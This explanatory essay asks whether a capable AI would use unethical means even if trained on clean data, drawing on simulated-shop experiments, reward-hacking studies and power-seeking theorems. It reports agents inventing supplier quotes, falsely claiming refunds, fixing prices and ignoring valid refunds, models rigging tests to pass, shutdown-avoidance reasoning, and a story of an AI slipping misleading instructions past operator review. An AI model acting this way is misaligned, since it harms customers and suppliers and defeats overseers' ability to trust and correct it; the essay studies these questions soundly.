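# Whether a capable AI would use unethical means to succeed even if trained on clean data

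## The question, the argument and four meanings of clean data

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Some of the behaviour it studies is misconduct, such as lying to people, cheating on tests of their work or breaking rules during a task. One explanation is that AI systems copy this conduct from the human writing on which developers train them. Another is that a system searching for the most effective way to reach a goal may arrive at deception, rule-breaking or harm by itself, even if nothing in its training data was unethical. Developers can solve the problem by cleaning the data if copying is the only cause, but not if the search for effective means is enough to produce misconduct.

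Take a small shop whose owner hands the running of it to an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools. The agent can send emails, order goods, set prices and move money. The owner gives it one instruction, to make the bank balance as large as possible by the end of the year. Among the means open to it are these five:

1. stock what sells, such as cold drinks in July;
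2. bargain with wholesalers by quoting real prices from their competitors;
3. bargain with wholesalers by quoting prices that it has made up;
4. refuse refunds to customers with a valid claim;
5. agree with the shop next door that neither will sell water for less than $3.

The first two are ordinary business. Inventing quotes, refusing valid refunds and fixing prices are wrong, but each can raise the bank balance, which doesn't show how the money was made.

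Andon Labs, an AI safety company, runs simulated versions of this shop. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final money balance, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs on experiments in which 20 commercial models ran such a business. The researchers neither told the agents to cut ethical corners nor forbade it. Some agents invented company policies to avoid returns, and three formed a price cartel. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, by Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), reproduces an email in which one agent proposes to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for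 water. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real shop, a small store in the company's San Francisco office that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for a month. All of these models had already trained on text full of human wrongdoing, so the shops illustrate the argument but cannot settle it.

### How a model comes to run a shop

The agent in such a shop is a language model, which developers make in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The training program compares each guess with the actual word, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a better guess more likely. The model learns what a wholesaler is without being told, because some grasp of what wholesalers do makes text about them easier to predict. It learns how people haggle in the same way, and how embezzlers hide money, if the text covers embezzlement.

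Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good replies to customers. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, a person or a program gives the results a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. This method doesn't need examples of good replies.

An objective is what people train or tell a system to achieve, often in the form of a score to raise. Means are the actions the system takes to achieve it. The shop example has two objectives that are easy to confuse, the reward used in training and the owner's instruction about the bank balance. The reward changed the agent's internal numbers during training and is no longer applied. The agent receives the instruction afterwards as text, and the money it earns doesn't change those numbers. So whether the agent pursues a higher balance, and how far it would go,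 depends on what training has made it do with instructions of that kind.

### The argument in four premises

1. A capable AI with a goal compares the available means by how well they achieve it.
2. It can work out unethical means that nobody has shown it.
3. Some of these means score best, because the objective leaves out part of what makes them wrong.
4. Clean training does not reliably give the AI a motive to reject such means in new situations.

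The argument applies only to systems that can compare different means to an end. A weaker system can only repeat what has worked before. A model might write out the comparison in its reasoning, or training might have left it with a tendency to choose whatever works. Either is enough for the argument, though a written comparison is easier to catch.

A capable agent could work out unethical means from honest examples. Suppose the shop agent has learned only from honest negotiations, and knows that a wholesaler who hears of a lower price elsewhere often lowers his own. Hearing of the price has the same effect on him in the moment whether or not the price is real. An agent that can predict the effect of a true sentence can also predict the effect of a false one, because both work through the listener's beliefs. Refusing a refund takes even less ingenuity, because the agent only has to notice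 that paying lowers the balance. Price fixing requires some knowledge of economics, which the agent can get from honest sources.

S(m) is the balance that a plan m produces, and W(m) is the wrong it does, counted in dollars for the sake of argument. The owner, on reflection, wants S(m) − W(m) to be large, but the instruction covers only S(m). Suppose 300 customers bring valid refund claims of $2.50 each. Paying them all costs $750, while refusing them all loses $200 worth of business, so the plan that refuses ends the year $550 ahead. Some of the wrong lowers S through lost business, and in a real shop fines and lawsuits would lower it further. The premise requires only that S leaves out some of the wrong. An agent that picks the plan with the highest S has then made no arithmetic mistake and no moral judgement. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) warns against inferring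 "ethically justified" from "optimal", and points out that almost any decision is optimal for something if framed the right way.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives a small example of the mechanism that involves nothing unethical. The researchers trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. With an exact reward, the model's true score on new cases rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. They also trained against a flawed checker, which tested whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision but could not detect unnecessary ones, and the model learned to pad its explanations with extra features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were sufficient, though word counts stayed unremarkable.

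Whether unethical means score best in the simulated shops is less clear. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* gives that model's balance on Vending-Bench 2 as $8,017.59, a record at the time, and cites Andon Labs' finding that it got there partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund, trying to coordinate prices, and deceiving suppliers about its purchase history. The use of these tactics in a record run does not establish that they earned the money. Epoch AI also notes Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. Most of the difference presumably comes from better buying and pricing, so at this level of skill an agent would gain far more from learning to trade than from fraud. I think the premise survives this fairly comfortably, because an agent can both stock the right drinks and refuse refunds.

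The last premise is the most open to dispute. A model trained without any examples of lying has neither a habit of lying nor a habit of refusing to lie. Clean examples might instil a general honesty that holds up in the shop, or they might instil something narrower. An agent that cares whether customers get what they are due and an agent that pays refunds whenever refunds are cheap can have the same spotless record in training, and they behave differently only when a refund becomes expensive. The premise claims only that training does not reliably produce the first agent, and leaves open how often it does.

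### "It can happen" and "it will happen"

The weak conclusion from these premises is that a capable AI with clean training can use unethical means to succeed. One good case would establish it. The strong conclusion is that such an AI will do so once it is capable enough. This is much harder to establish, because unethical options would have to keep working better than ethical ones as the range of options grows, and nothing the system learned in training could be enough to stop it from using them.

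*An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about an AI that chooses the strategy with the highest risk-adjusted return. Even if only a small fraction of the available strategies are unethical, the probability that the AI picks an unethical one tends to 1 as the number of strategies grows, unless returns are fat-tailed (meaning that extreme results are not very rare) or the objective includes a large enough penalty for the risk of acting unethically. Apart from those exceptions, the result is close to the strong conclusion. But the theorem assumes that training has left the AI with no motive except maximising that return.

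The shop experiments offer little support for the strong conclusion so far. Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails between agents from 13 leading models and classed 12.6% of them as misaligned, a category that covers false factual claims, manipulation, collusion and threats. A model's performance rank did not predict its rate of misaligned emails. However, all 13 models are near the frontier and span a narrow range of capability, so the study could have missed a real link. The data do rule out the idea that better models have stopped behaving this way. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that called for refunds.

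"It will happen" can also come true simply because an agent handles many cases. If an agent wrongly refuses 1% of valid refund claims, independently each time, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal in 300 claims is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This result requires only the weak conclusion and a large number of claims, and doesn't depend on the agent's capability. A single lapse in a long deployment is therefore poor evidence for the strong conclusion.

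### Four meanings of clean data

People who call training data clean may have different guarantees in mind. In practice, a developer who secures one of the four below may have none of the others.

| Name | Condition | For the shop agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean text | No unethical conduct appears anywhere in the training text | No swindles, no lying letters, no cartel cases |
| Clean demonstrations | Every example for the model to imitate is ethical | Sample emails tell the truth and grant valid refunds |
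| Correct rewards | Every label or reward on a training case is right | No dishonest email ever earned a good mark |
| Sound tasks | No training task has a flaw that the model could exploit | In the practice shop, cheating never pays |

Clean text contains no examples of unethical conduct for a model to copy, and no accounts of why fraud is wrong. A model could still learn arithmetic, prices and what people believe when they read an email, which is all that the invented quote required. No published experiment seems to have trained a highly capable model on such a corpus. It is hard to picture one, because it would have to exclude newspapers, law reports, most novels and nearly all of history. Some experiments do a limited version of this by filtering particular kinds of content out of pretraining text.

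Clean demonstrations are much easier to get than clean pretraining text, because a fine-tuning set is small enough for people to check. They prevent the model from learning to imitate misconduct during fine-tuning. But the pretraining text still includes misconduct such as embezzlement, and the model will still face situations that no example covers.

Correct rewards mean that training never directly strengthens misconduct, but this guarantee covers only the training cases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treated one scoring model as the truth, trained proxy scorers on its preferences, and then used a proxy to pick the best of many candidate answers. This could produce reward hacking, in which the proxy's score rises in a way that defeats its purpose (a form of specification gaming), even when the labels contained no noise. Noisy labels and a smaller training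 set each made the problem worse. A scorer trained on perfect labels can still misjudge answers unlike those it learned from, and picking the highest-scoring of many answers tends to select ones it has overrated.

A reward can also score answers correctly without accounting for how the model reached them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on science benchmarks, offers a conjecture of this kind but does not claim to have shown the cause. If the reward depends only on matching the final answer, guessing and then verifying always beats giving up, and the model gets the same reward whether it derived the answer or searched for it. On this view, the model learns a method its designers did not want even though every label is correct.

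It is also hard to find out whether rewards were correct in the first place. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning where a program checks the answers, rising rewards can hide a growing share of hacks, and the training record cannot expose them. If the checking program is the only source of information about correctness, even a full log of prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients fits more than one account of which responses were truly correct. Developers would need an outside check, and would then have to vouch for its accuracy.

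*SimHack* (2026) describes an unsound task in which a model writes code for programming problems. The model earns 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3 if the code passes either the real tests or a weaker check, so the full reward is 3.5 either way. In one version, the prompt mentions that a function named run_tests() will evaluate the solution but never shows the function, so the model can write its own run_tests() and pass that. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) compares models from training environments of this general kind with models from environments without loopholes. When the prompt for a maths problem contained a hint to the answer, a small Qwen model learned to copy the hint, and it failed once the researchers removed or replaced the hint.

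Soundness is a stricter condition than correct rewards, because every reward can be correct when a task has a flaw that no attempt in training happens to find. Sound tasks remove all practice in exploiting flaws. But however carefully the developers built the practice shop, the owner's instruction for the real one arrives after training and is itself a flawed objective, because only dollars count toward it.

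A learner with no human data is the limiting case. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Such a learner's text and demonstrations are trivially clean because it has none, though its rewards and tasks may still be faulty. If it deceives or colludes, it cannot have copied that from people. Li and colleagues cite 2020 work by Emilio Calvano and others in which simple pricing programs learned tacit collusion by trial and error. Results like that are the clearest evidence on whether misconduct depends on copying. But a learner without human data also had no chance to pick up scruples from people, so its behaviour is only a loose guide to that of a model trained on a lot of decent human writing.

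### A history book and an honest answer

The strict definition of clean text would exclude a history book that explains a famous fraud step by step and condemns it, because the book describes the conduct. A looser definition would keep the book because the author's judgement is sound. But the looser definition works only if the model learns the condemnation along with the facts, and there is some evidence that a model can learn the facts without it.

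In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents that stated false facts, then tried adding a plain warning to each document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the models could easily identify such documents as untrustworthy. Training on them still shifted the models' beliefs, though the warnings weakened the effect. The shift disappeared only when the researchers explicitly trained the model to pretend that the documents were true. In separate experiments covered by the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models trained on documents denying that the singer Ed Sheeran was an Olympic-class sprinter still predicted that he would win a race "by a massive margin". Specific corrections reduced belief in six such claims to 39.9% on average. According to the report, the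 effect extended to documents meant as warnings.

These results make it unsafe to assume that a condemned example is harmless, but they don't show that the history book is dangerous, because a false belief about a sprinter is different from a disposition to commit fraud. The strict definition is the useful one for testing the argument because only it excludes copying. It may well be the worse choice for training a decent shop agent, since it removes the explanations of what fraud does to people.

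The other hard example is an honest answer that a model reached after reasoning about cheating. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment that produced many such answers. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the supplied test cases was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. With a prompt that encouraged this, the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers threw out every cheating solution and fine-tuned the model on the honest ones, with the encouraging prompt removed. The model then cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they trained on honest solutions without changing the prompt, cheating fell.

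The likely cause is the reasoning that accompanied the honest code. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. A reader of the post suspected a selection effect, in which filtering keeps the problems that are hard to cheat on. The researchers replied that they had sampled ten attempts per problem, so even problems with high cheating rates could often contribute an honest solution. Training other OpenAI models on the same data also produced more cheating than standard training did, which is evidence against a quirk of GPT-4o-mini being the whole explanation. The researchers say that this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, and they confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it.

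The final answers in that experiment were clean by any standard, but the model's pretraining text was not. The demonstrations were clean if they consist only of the final code, but many were not if they include the reasoning, so a developer who wants clean demonstrations has to inspect the reasoning too. But a rule that bans all thought of cheating would also ban reasoning in which a model notices an opportunity to cheat, considers it, and rejects it for a good reason, which is close to what the shop agent should learn. The test for reasoning therefore has to be whether it treats cheating as an option to be weighed by its payoff, and that is harder to label than a line of code.

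### What "unethical" means when intentions are in dispute

Lying, in the ordinary sense, requires an intention to deceive, and people disagree about whether a language model has intentions at all. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the shop agents' reasoning logs can read like *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" of criminal law. Others will attribute that resemblance to the many descriptions of guilty minds in human writing.

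A model's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence of whether it intends to deceive. *Trilemma* (2026) studies agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. In one example, two employees, Alice and Carol, have each privately refused to work with Bob, who can only work on one of the tasks. The agent plans to put Alice on the other task but cannot tell her why, so it considers telling her that she is well suited to it. In its reasoning, the agent first acknowledges that this would contradict Alice's own assessment, then concludes that the claim is "not a lie". About half of the runs that contained misdirection showed this kind of motivated reasoning. If conduct counted as unethical only when an agent stated an intention to deceive, an agent could avoid the label by convincing itself that it wasn't lying, even though Alice would be just as misled.

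To deal with the problem, Li and colleagues classify each email by what it does, such as proposing a price agreement or making a claim that the simulator's records contradict, and examine the agent's reasoning for intent in a separate step. They compare this with competition law, where an agreement to fix prices is a violation whether or not anyone carries it out. Under their categories, an agent that raises its own prices, however steeply, is competing in the ordinary way, and only coordination with a rival counts against it.

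But a definition based on conduct alone is too broad for an argument about means. A shop agent that misremembers a supplier's price and repeats it has made a false statement, but not in order to gain anything. So an AI system uses unethical means when it does something that would count as deceiving, cheating, coercing, harming or breaking a legitimate rule if a person did it, *and* does it because the action serves the objective. "Because" can be defined without taking a view about machine minds, by whether the behaviour changes when the payoff changes. If the agent refuses valid refunds while refusal raises the balance, and starts paying them when the owner adds a penalty larger than the saving, then refusal was a means to raise the balance. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* uses a similar test when it replaces a correct hint with a wrong one to find out whether a model was relying on the hint.

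Some cases are still hard to classify. In the Harvard experiments, the agents paid a fee for the computation they used. Their logs show that they first weighed refund requests with some care, but later dismissed most of them outright, often without review. Any one of the later refusals might contain no false statement and no plan to cheat anyone. Yet the customers lost their money, and the agents had stopped reviewing requests because of the fee. Under the payoff test, this counts as unethical means if the agents would go back to reading the complaints once computation was free.

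## How a harmless goal can give reasons for harmful means

It is not very surprising if an agent told to maximise a bank balance is somewhat dishonest about money. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) started with a more innocent example, a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so plans in which it stays on score better. It would also play better with more computing power. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that money would help, since the robot could buy chess books and hire tutors. Most of this reasoning would also apply to a robot with a different goal.

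In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Some things help with so many goals, in so many situations, that he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Pursuing one of these because it helps with something else is called instrumental reasoning. The first two amount to freedom from interference, because people can switch an agent off or change its goals.

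An agent with a modest goal may still have a reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count, and then to check that the first check was right, as long as this doesn't require giving up anything it cares about. But he also says an agent may have no reason to gather extra resources if they are hard to obtain.

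### From a useful thing to a wrongful act

A chess robot with a use for money could earn it by giving lessons. It has an overall reason to steal only if stealing is easier than earning, allowing for the risk of getting caught, and no other aim or habit of the robot outweighs the gain.

Omohundro built the second assumption into his example. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) compares the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess and says that such systems don't particularly care whom they hurt in getting resources. That is a fair description of a robot whose only goal is chess, but instrumental convergence doesn't settle whether a trained AI would be like that.

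An agent has a more direct reason to deceive people when avoiding their interference would help it reach its goal. Suppose the shop's owner would switch the agent off if she knew how it handled refunds. Hiding this from her would keep the agent running. But the agent could also try to persuade her that the refund policy was reasonable, or start paying refunds. It would choose deception only if that worked better than these alternatives and it had no other motive against deceiving her.

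Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) raises a different objection, that a program's goal has meaning only within the options its designers set for it. This works well for an ordinary chess program, which searches over chess moves and can't consider theft, but poorly for the shop agent, whose options include every email it could write.

### Counting goals in a small decision tree

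In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the informal argument into a theorem. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and its goal can be any reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The theorem is about optimal agents, which always act to collect the most reward.

Suppose the owner comes to switch the shop agent off. If the agent stays on, it can sell either drinks or snacks from then on.

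```
Start ── allow shutdown ── Off
   └──── stay on ──┬────── Drinks
                   └────── Snacks
```

If the agent cares only about which of the three end states it reaches, and is never indifferent between two of them, there are six possible goals.

| Order of preference | Best choice at the start |
| --- | --- |
| Off, Drinks, Snacks | Allow shutdown |
| Off, Snacks, Drinks | Allow shutdown |
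| Drinks, Off, Snacks | Stay on |
| Drinks, Snacks, Off | Stay on |
| Snacks, Off, Drinks | Stay on |
| Snacks, Drinks, Off | Stay on |

Staying on is best for four out of six goals. With ten products to choose from, it would be best for ten out of every eleven.

The proof swaps Off and Drinks in the ranking of any goal that favours shutdown. This produces a goal that favours staying on, and different starting goals produce different new ones. So at least as many goals favour staying on as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues generalise this to any fork where one branch contains a copy of the other under different labels, and where the agent can't reach either set of outcomes by another route.

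They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent with a given goal can collect from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't influence it. E averages over goals. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction between Drinks and Snacks has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

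In a larger example, Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of lasting outcomes open. Most reward functions on Pac-Man's rules therefore favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorem involves no training data, so its result doesn't depend on copying. For the same reason, it doesn't show which goals training produces. Turner and colleagues also point out that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complex environments. They conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers others.

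### What the count leaves out

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires come at random from all possible desires. He distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values his time more. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to seek advanced technology or hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery.

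Gallow finds that an AI with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that leave it more choices later. He finds no similar bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The bias towards later choices resembles the result in the decision tree, but an agent can keep many choices open without gaining power over anyone. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support a forecast of catastrophe.

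Philosophers also dispute other steps in the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue, contrary to Bostrom, that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that two existing accounts don't support the frightening conclusions.

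One reply to Gallow is that a far more capable AI would find resources easy to get, so there would be little difference between having them and pursuing them. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about its desires. This seems too quick for drawbacks such as time and the risk of failure, because greater skill tends to reduce both, whatever the agent wants.

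David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises power-seeking theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several aims can have a reason to do something and still not do it.

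Thorstad also objects to counting end states. If Off in the decision tree is split into three states, with a black, blue or green screen, then three of the five end states are versions of Off, and shutdown is best for three goals in every five. His own example is Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the number of states predicts behaviour, designers can make an AI safe by offering it Dreamland. But if a sophisticated AI would treat all the sheep states as much the same, counting them is a bad guide to what it will do. I don't see a good reply for anyone who reads the theorem as a forecast.

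Thorstad's remaining objection is that nobody trains an AI by shuffling rewards among states. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. A swapped version of his values would favour robbing her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up with those values. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

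Thorstad's main target is the claim that many AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Refusing $750 in refunds is far less serious. He admits that he sometimes bends his own scruples, and an agent that sometimes did the same would be enough to support the weak conclusion that misconduct can happen. But his point about competing values applies at every scale, and it bears directly on the premise that clean training does not reliably supply such values.

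As evidence that current systems have them, he reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task with money at stake. GPT-4o also learned from text that contains both wrongdoing and arguments against it, so its answer doesn't show what a model trained on clean text would do.

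### Working out a lie from true statements

An agent with a strong reason to deceive still has to find a deception that works. As with the invented quote earlier, it can find one using just a model of what people believe, which also lets it work out how much a lie is worth. Suppose a wholesaler charges the shop $1.00 a can but matches any rival price he finds believable. Over several months the agent has reported only real quotes, from $0.70 to $0.95, and he has matched every one. The agent can learn from this record that he charges whatever price it reports, at least within that range.

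Today the best real quote is $0.90. On an order of 1,000 cans, reporting it saves $100, while claiming to have a quote of $0.70 saves $300. The agent can calculate both figures using the rule it learned from honest quotes.

Suppose the wholesaler now checks quotes after the sale with probability c and stops dealing with the shop if he finds a lie, which costs the shop $1,000. Lying pays better when 300 − 1,000c is greater than 100, that is, when he checks less than 20% of the time. An agent that had traded only under frequent checks could have a perfect record and start lying when the checks stopped. In Bostrom's extreme case, a superintelligent agent might act morally for as long as that was the best way to calculate digits of pi, then take "a sinister turn" if destroying humanity would yield more digits.

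Misleading behavior doesn't require a model of anyone's beliefs. *Thoughts on solving deep deception* discusses simulated organisms that evolved to pause their replication while a researcher was testing them. They had no plan to fool anyone. The behavior evolved because organisms that paused during the test survived it. They also had no human writing to copy, so their data was as clean as it could be. However, they are very different from a capable AI that compares ways to reach a goal.

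### Blocking one route at a time

The obvious remedy is to train the deceptive thoughts out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, tells a story in *Deep Deceptiveness* about how this could fail. Johnson and Anand, in slides on *Deep Deceptiveness*, list its steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Developers train an AI against every hint of deceptiveness, then ask it to develop a bacterium with a diamond-like shell.
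2. The AI sends batches of instructions to a laboratory, where people check them before running the experiments.
3. It starts a separate line of reasoning about what might go wrong, and notices that one overlong instruction could tie up the laboratory for 200 years.
4. It also notices that the operators' reviews cause delays. The specific thought of cutting the operators out comes up, and its training blocks that thought.
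5. The generic thought of starting a new line of reasoning to deal with a problem also comes up. Training doesn't block it, because it contains nothing deceptive.

The new line of reasoning might start only from the problem that one stage of the work is too slow. Instructions that the operators misunderstand, and therefore approve quickly, would solve it. The AI could reach that answer without having a thought that looks like a plan to deceive. Soares argues that deception is useful because of how the world is arranged, and that a general problem solver tends to find useful strategies. Training the AI not to think in one recognisable way doesn't make deception less useful or the AI worse at finding it.

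The developers in the story not only leave deception out of the training data but also penalise it. But this is a story, and it assumes that their training removes particular thoughts without changing what the AI cares about. If training had also made the AI care whether the operators understood what they were approving, the AI could have rejected the misleading instructions even while following its new line of reasoning. Soares describes how one kind of training could fail, but does not estimate how often it would.

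Something similar can happen when people forbid actions instead of thoughts. If they forbid a planner's best plan, it tends to choose the most similar plan that is still allowed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, calls this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". The shop agent, for example, has at least four ways to haggle over its 1,000 cans, so forbidding one would still leave others.

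| What the agent quotes | Saving |
| --- | --- |
| An invented price of $0.70 | $300 |
| A real price of $0.72 that expired last month | $280 |
| A real price of $0.75 that applies only to much larger orders | $250 |
| Today's real price of $0.90 | $100 |

If the owner forbids invented prices, the agent switches to the expired one and loses only $20. If she forbids expired prices as well, it quotes the bulk price and leaves out the minimum order. These plans score almost as well as the original because they also make the wholesaler think the shop can buy for less than it can. They are harder for the owner to spot.

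Omohundro's talk includes an early version of the idea. He predicts that a system with a reason to modify itself will treat any barriers to doing so as "problems to solve". If its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build a separate program to do the changed computations. The shop owner could instead forbid any statement meant to leave a wholesaler with a false belief, which would cover all three dishonest quotes. But training would have to make the agent apply this rule to cases she hadn't thought of.

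### Knowing that a lie is wrong

An agent could understand that all three quotes are dishonest and use them anyway. Bostrom's more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate goals can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A planner with this skill can use people's disapproval of lying to predict when they will get angry, even if it has no objection to lying.

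Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that fraud is wrong and lose interest in committing it. This reply depends on versions of realism in which nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in that framework.

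Bostrom has several answers to the realist's argument. If David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire, the argument fails. Even if Hume was wrong, the orthogonality thesis can survive, because an agent's other desires might outweigh a motivating moral belief, or an agent might be an excellent planner but lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be very good at planning.

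The main question is whether an agent that plans well will also understand morality. Haggling over cans doesn't seem to require much moral understanding, since the agent needed only a rule about which prices the wholesaler believes. The realist's case is stronger when an agent understands people deeply enough to deal with them in any situation, because it is less clear that such an agent could miss why lying to the wholesaler wrongs him. *Arguing orthogonality* defends a narrower form of the thesis. It first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and in our universe. It then argues that if people can build human-level AIs, they can build them with a very broad range of goals, and extends this result to any superintelligence they could build.

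All of this concerns what is possible. Bostrom says the thesis doesn't make it easy to give an AI a particular goal, and it doesn't establish which goals training will tend to produce. But it does mean that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good conduct. If the strongest form of the realist's reply were true, a sufficiently intelligent AI would behave well whatever its training data contained, so clean data would be unnecessary.

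### Planners or bundles of habits

Most of these arguments assume that an AI is a planner with stable goals, but a trained model may be more like a bundle of habits that sometimes conflict. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would resolve these conflicts. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy, and a system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove preferences like these. Bostrom is more doubtful, because an agent that never meets anyone who exploits its inconsistencies may gain too little from removing them to justify the effort.

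*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studies the question by measurement. Its starting point is Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory of 2023, on which more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. The researchers looked at how a model's results vary across attempts at the same task, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, while variance is inconsistency between attempts. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. Failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong objective when bias dominates, and more like industrial accidents when variance dominates.

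The main finding is that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, even when the researchers controlled for task difficulty. The effect of model size differed between experiments. In a synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. The language models in the study had ordinary pretraining, so the results don't come from models trained on clean data. But they do count against the idea that a capable AI would pursue one wrong goal through thousands of steps, as it would need to do to hoard resources or hide its plans for months.

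They count for less against brief misconduct. Suppose the shop agent wrongly refuses a valid refund with probability p, where a refusal scores 1 and a payment scores 0. The correct score is 0, so bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is p, which makes the error-incoherence 1 − p. An agent that refuses one valid claim in ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%, and any fault that occurs in fewer than half of the attempts counts as mostly variance on this scoring.

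Yet that agent might refuse 2% of $0.50 claims, 10% of $2.50 claims and 30% of $20 claims. It would refuse larger claims more often, even though its behaviour on any single claim would be erratic. Under the payoff test, the refusals would count as a means of protecting the balance. That could be true even if, as some researchers hold, reward only shapes a model's habits and never gives it a goal, because a habit can also vary with the amount at stake.

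## Why a wider search is more likely to end in an unethical choice

So far the shop agent has chosen among a handful of quotes and refund policies, but a more capable agent could compare thousands of complete business plans. A theorem by Beale and colleagues (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2020) gives conditions under which comparing more plans makes an unethical choice more likely. It concerns picking the highest number from a large set and, like Turner and colleagues' theorem, involves no training data.

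### A cost missing from the calculation

One of the paper's examples is car insurance. In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums to a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than to a John Smith whose other details were identical. A strategy here is a rule that turns a customer's details into a quote. A rule that discriminates by name may look profitable, but regulators can fine the company and customers can boycott it once they find out. Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if it carries a risk of penalties like these. They write the owner's true return as

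T = A − C + Q

A is the apparent return, which the AI tries to maximise. C is the cost of later penalties, which is zero for an ethical strategy. Q covers every other error in the AI's forecast. All returns are adjusted for risk.

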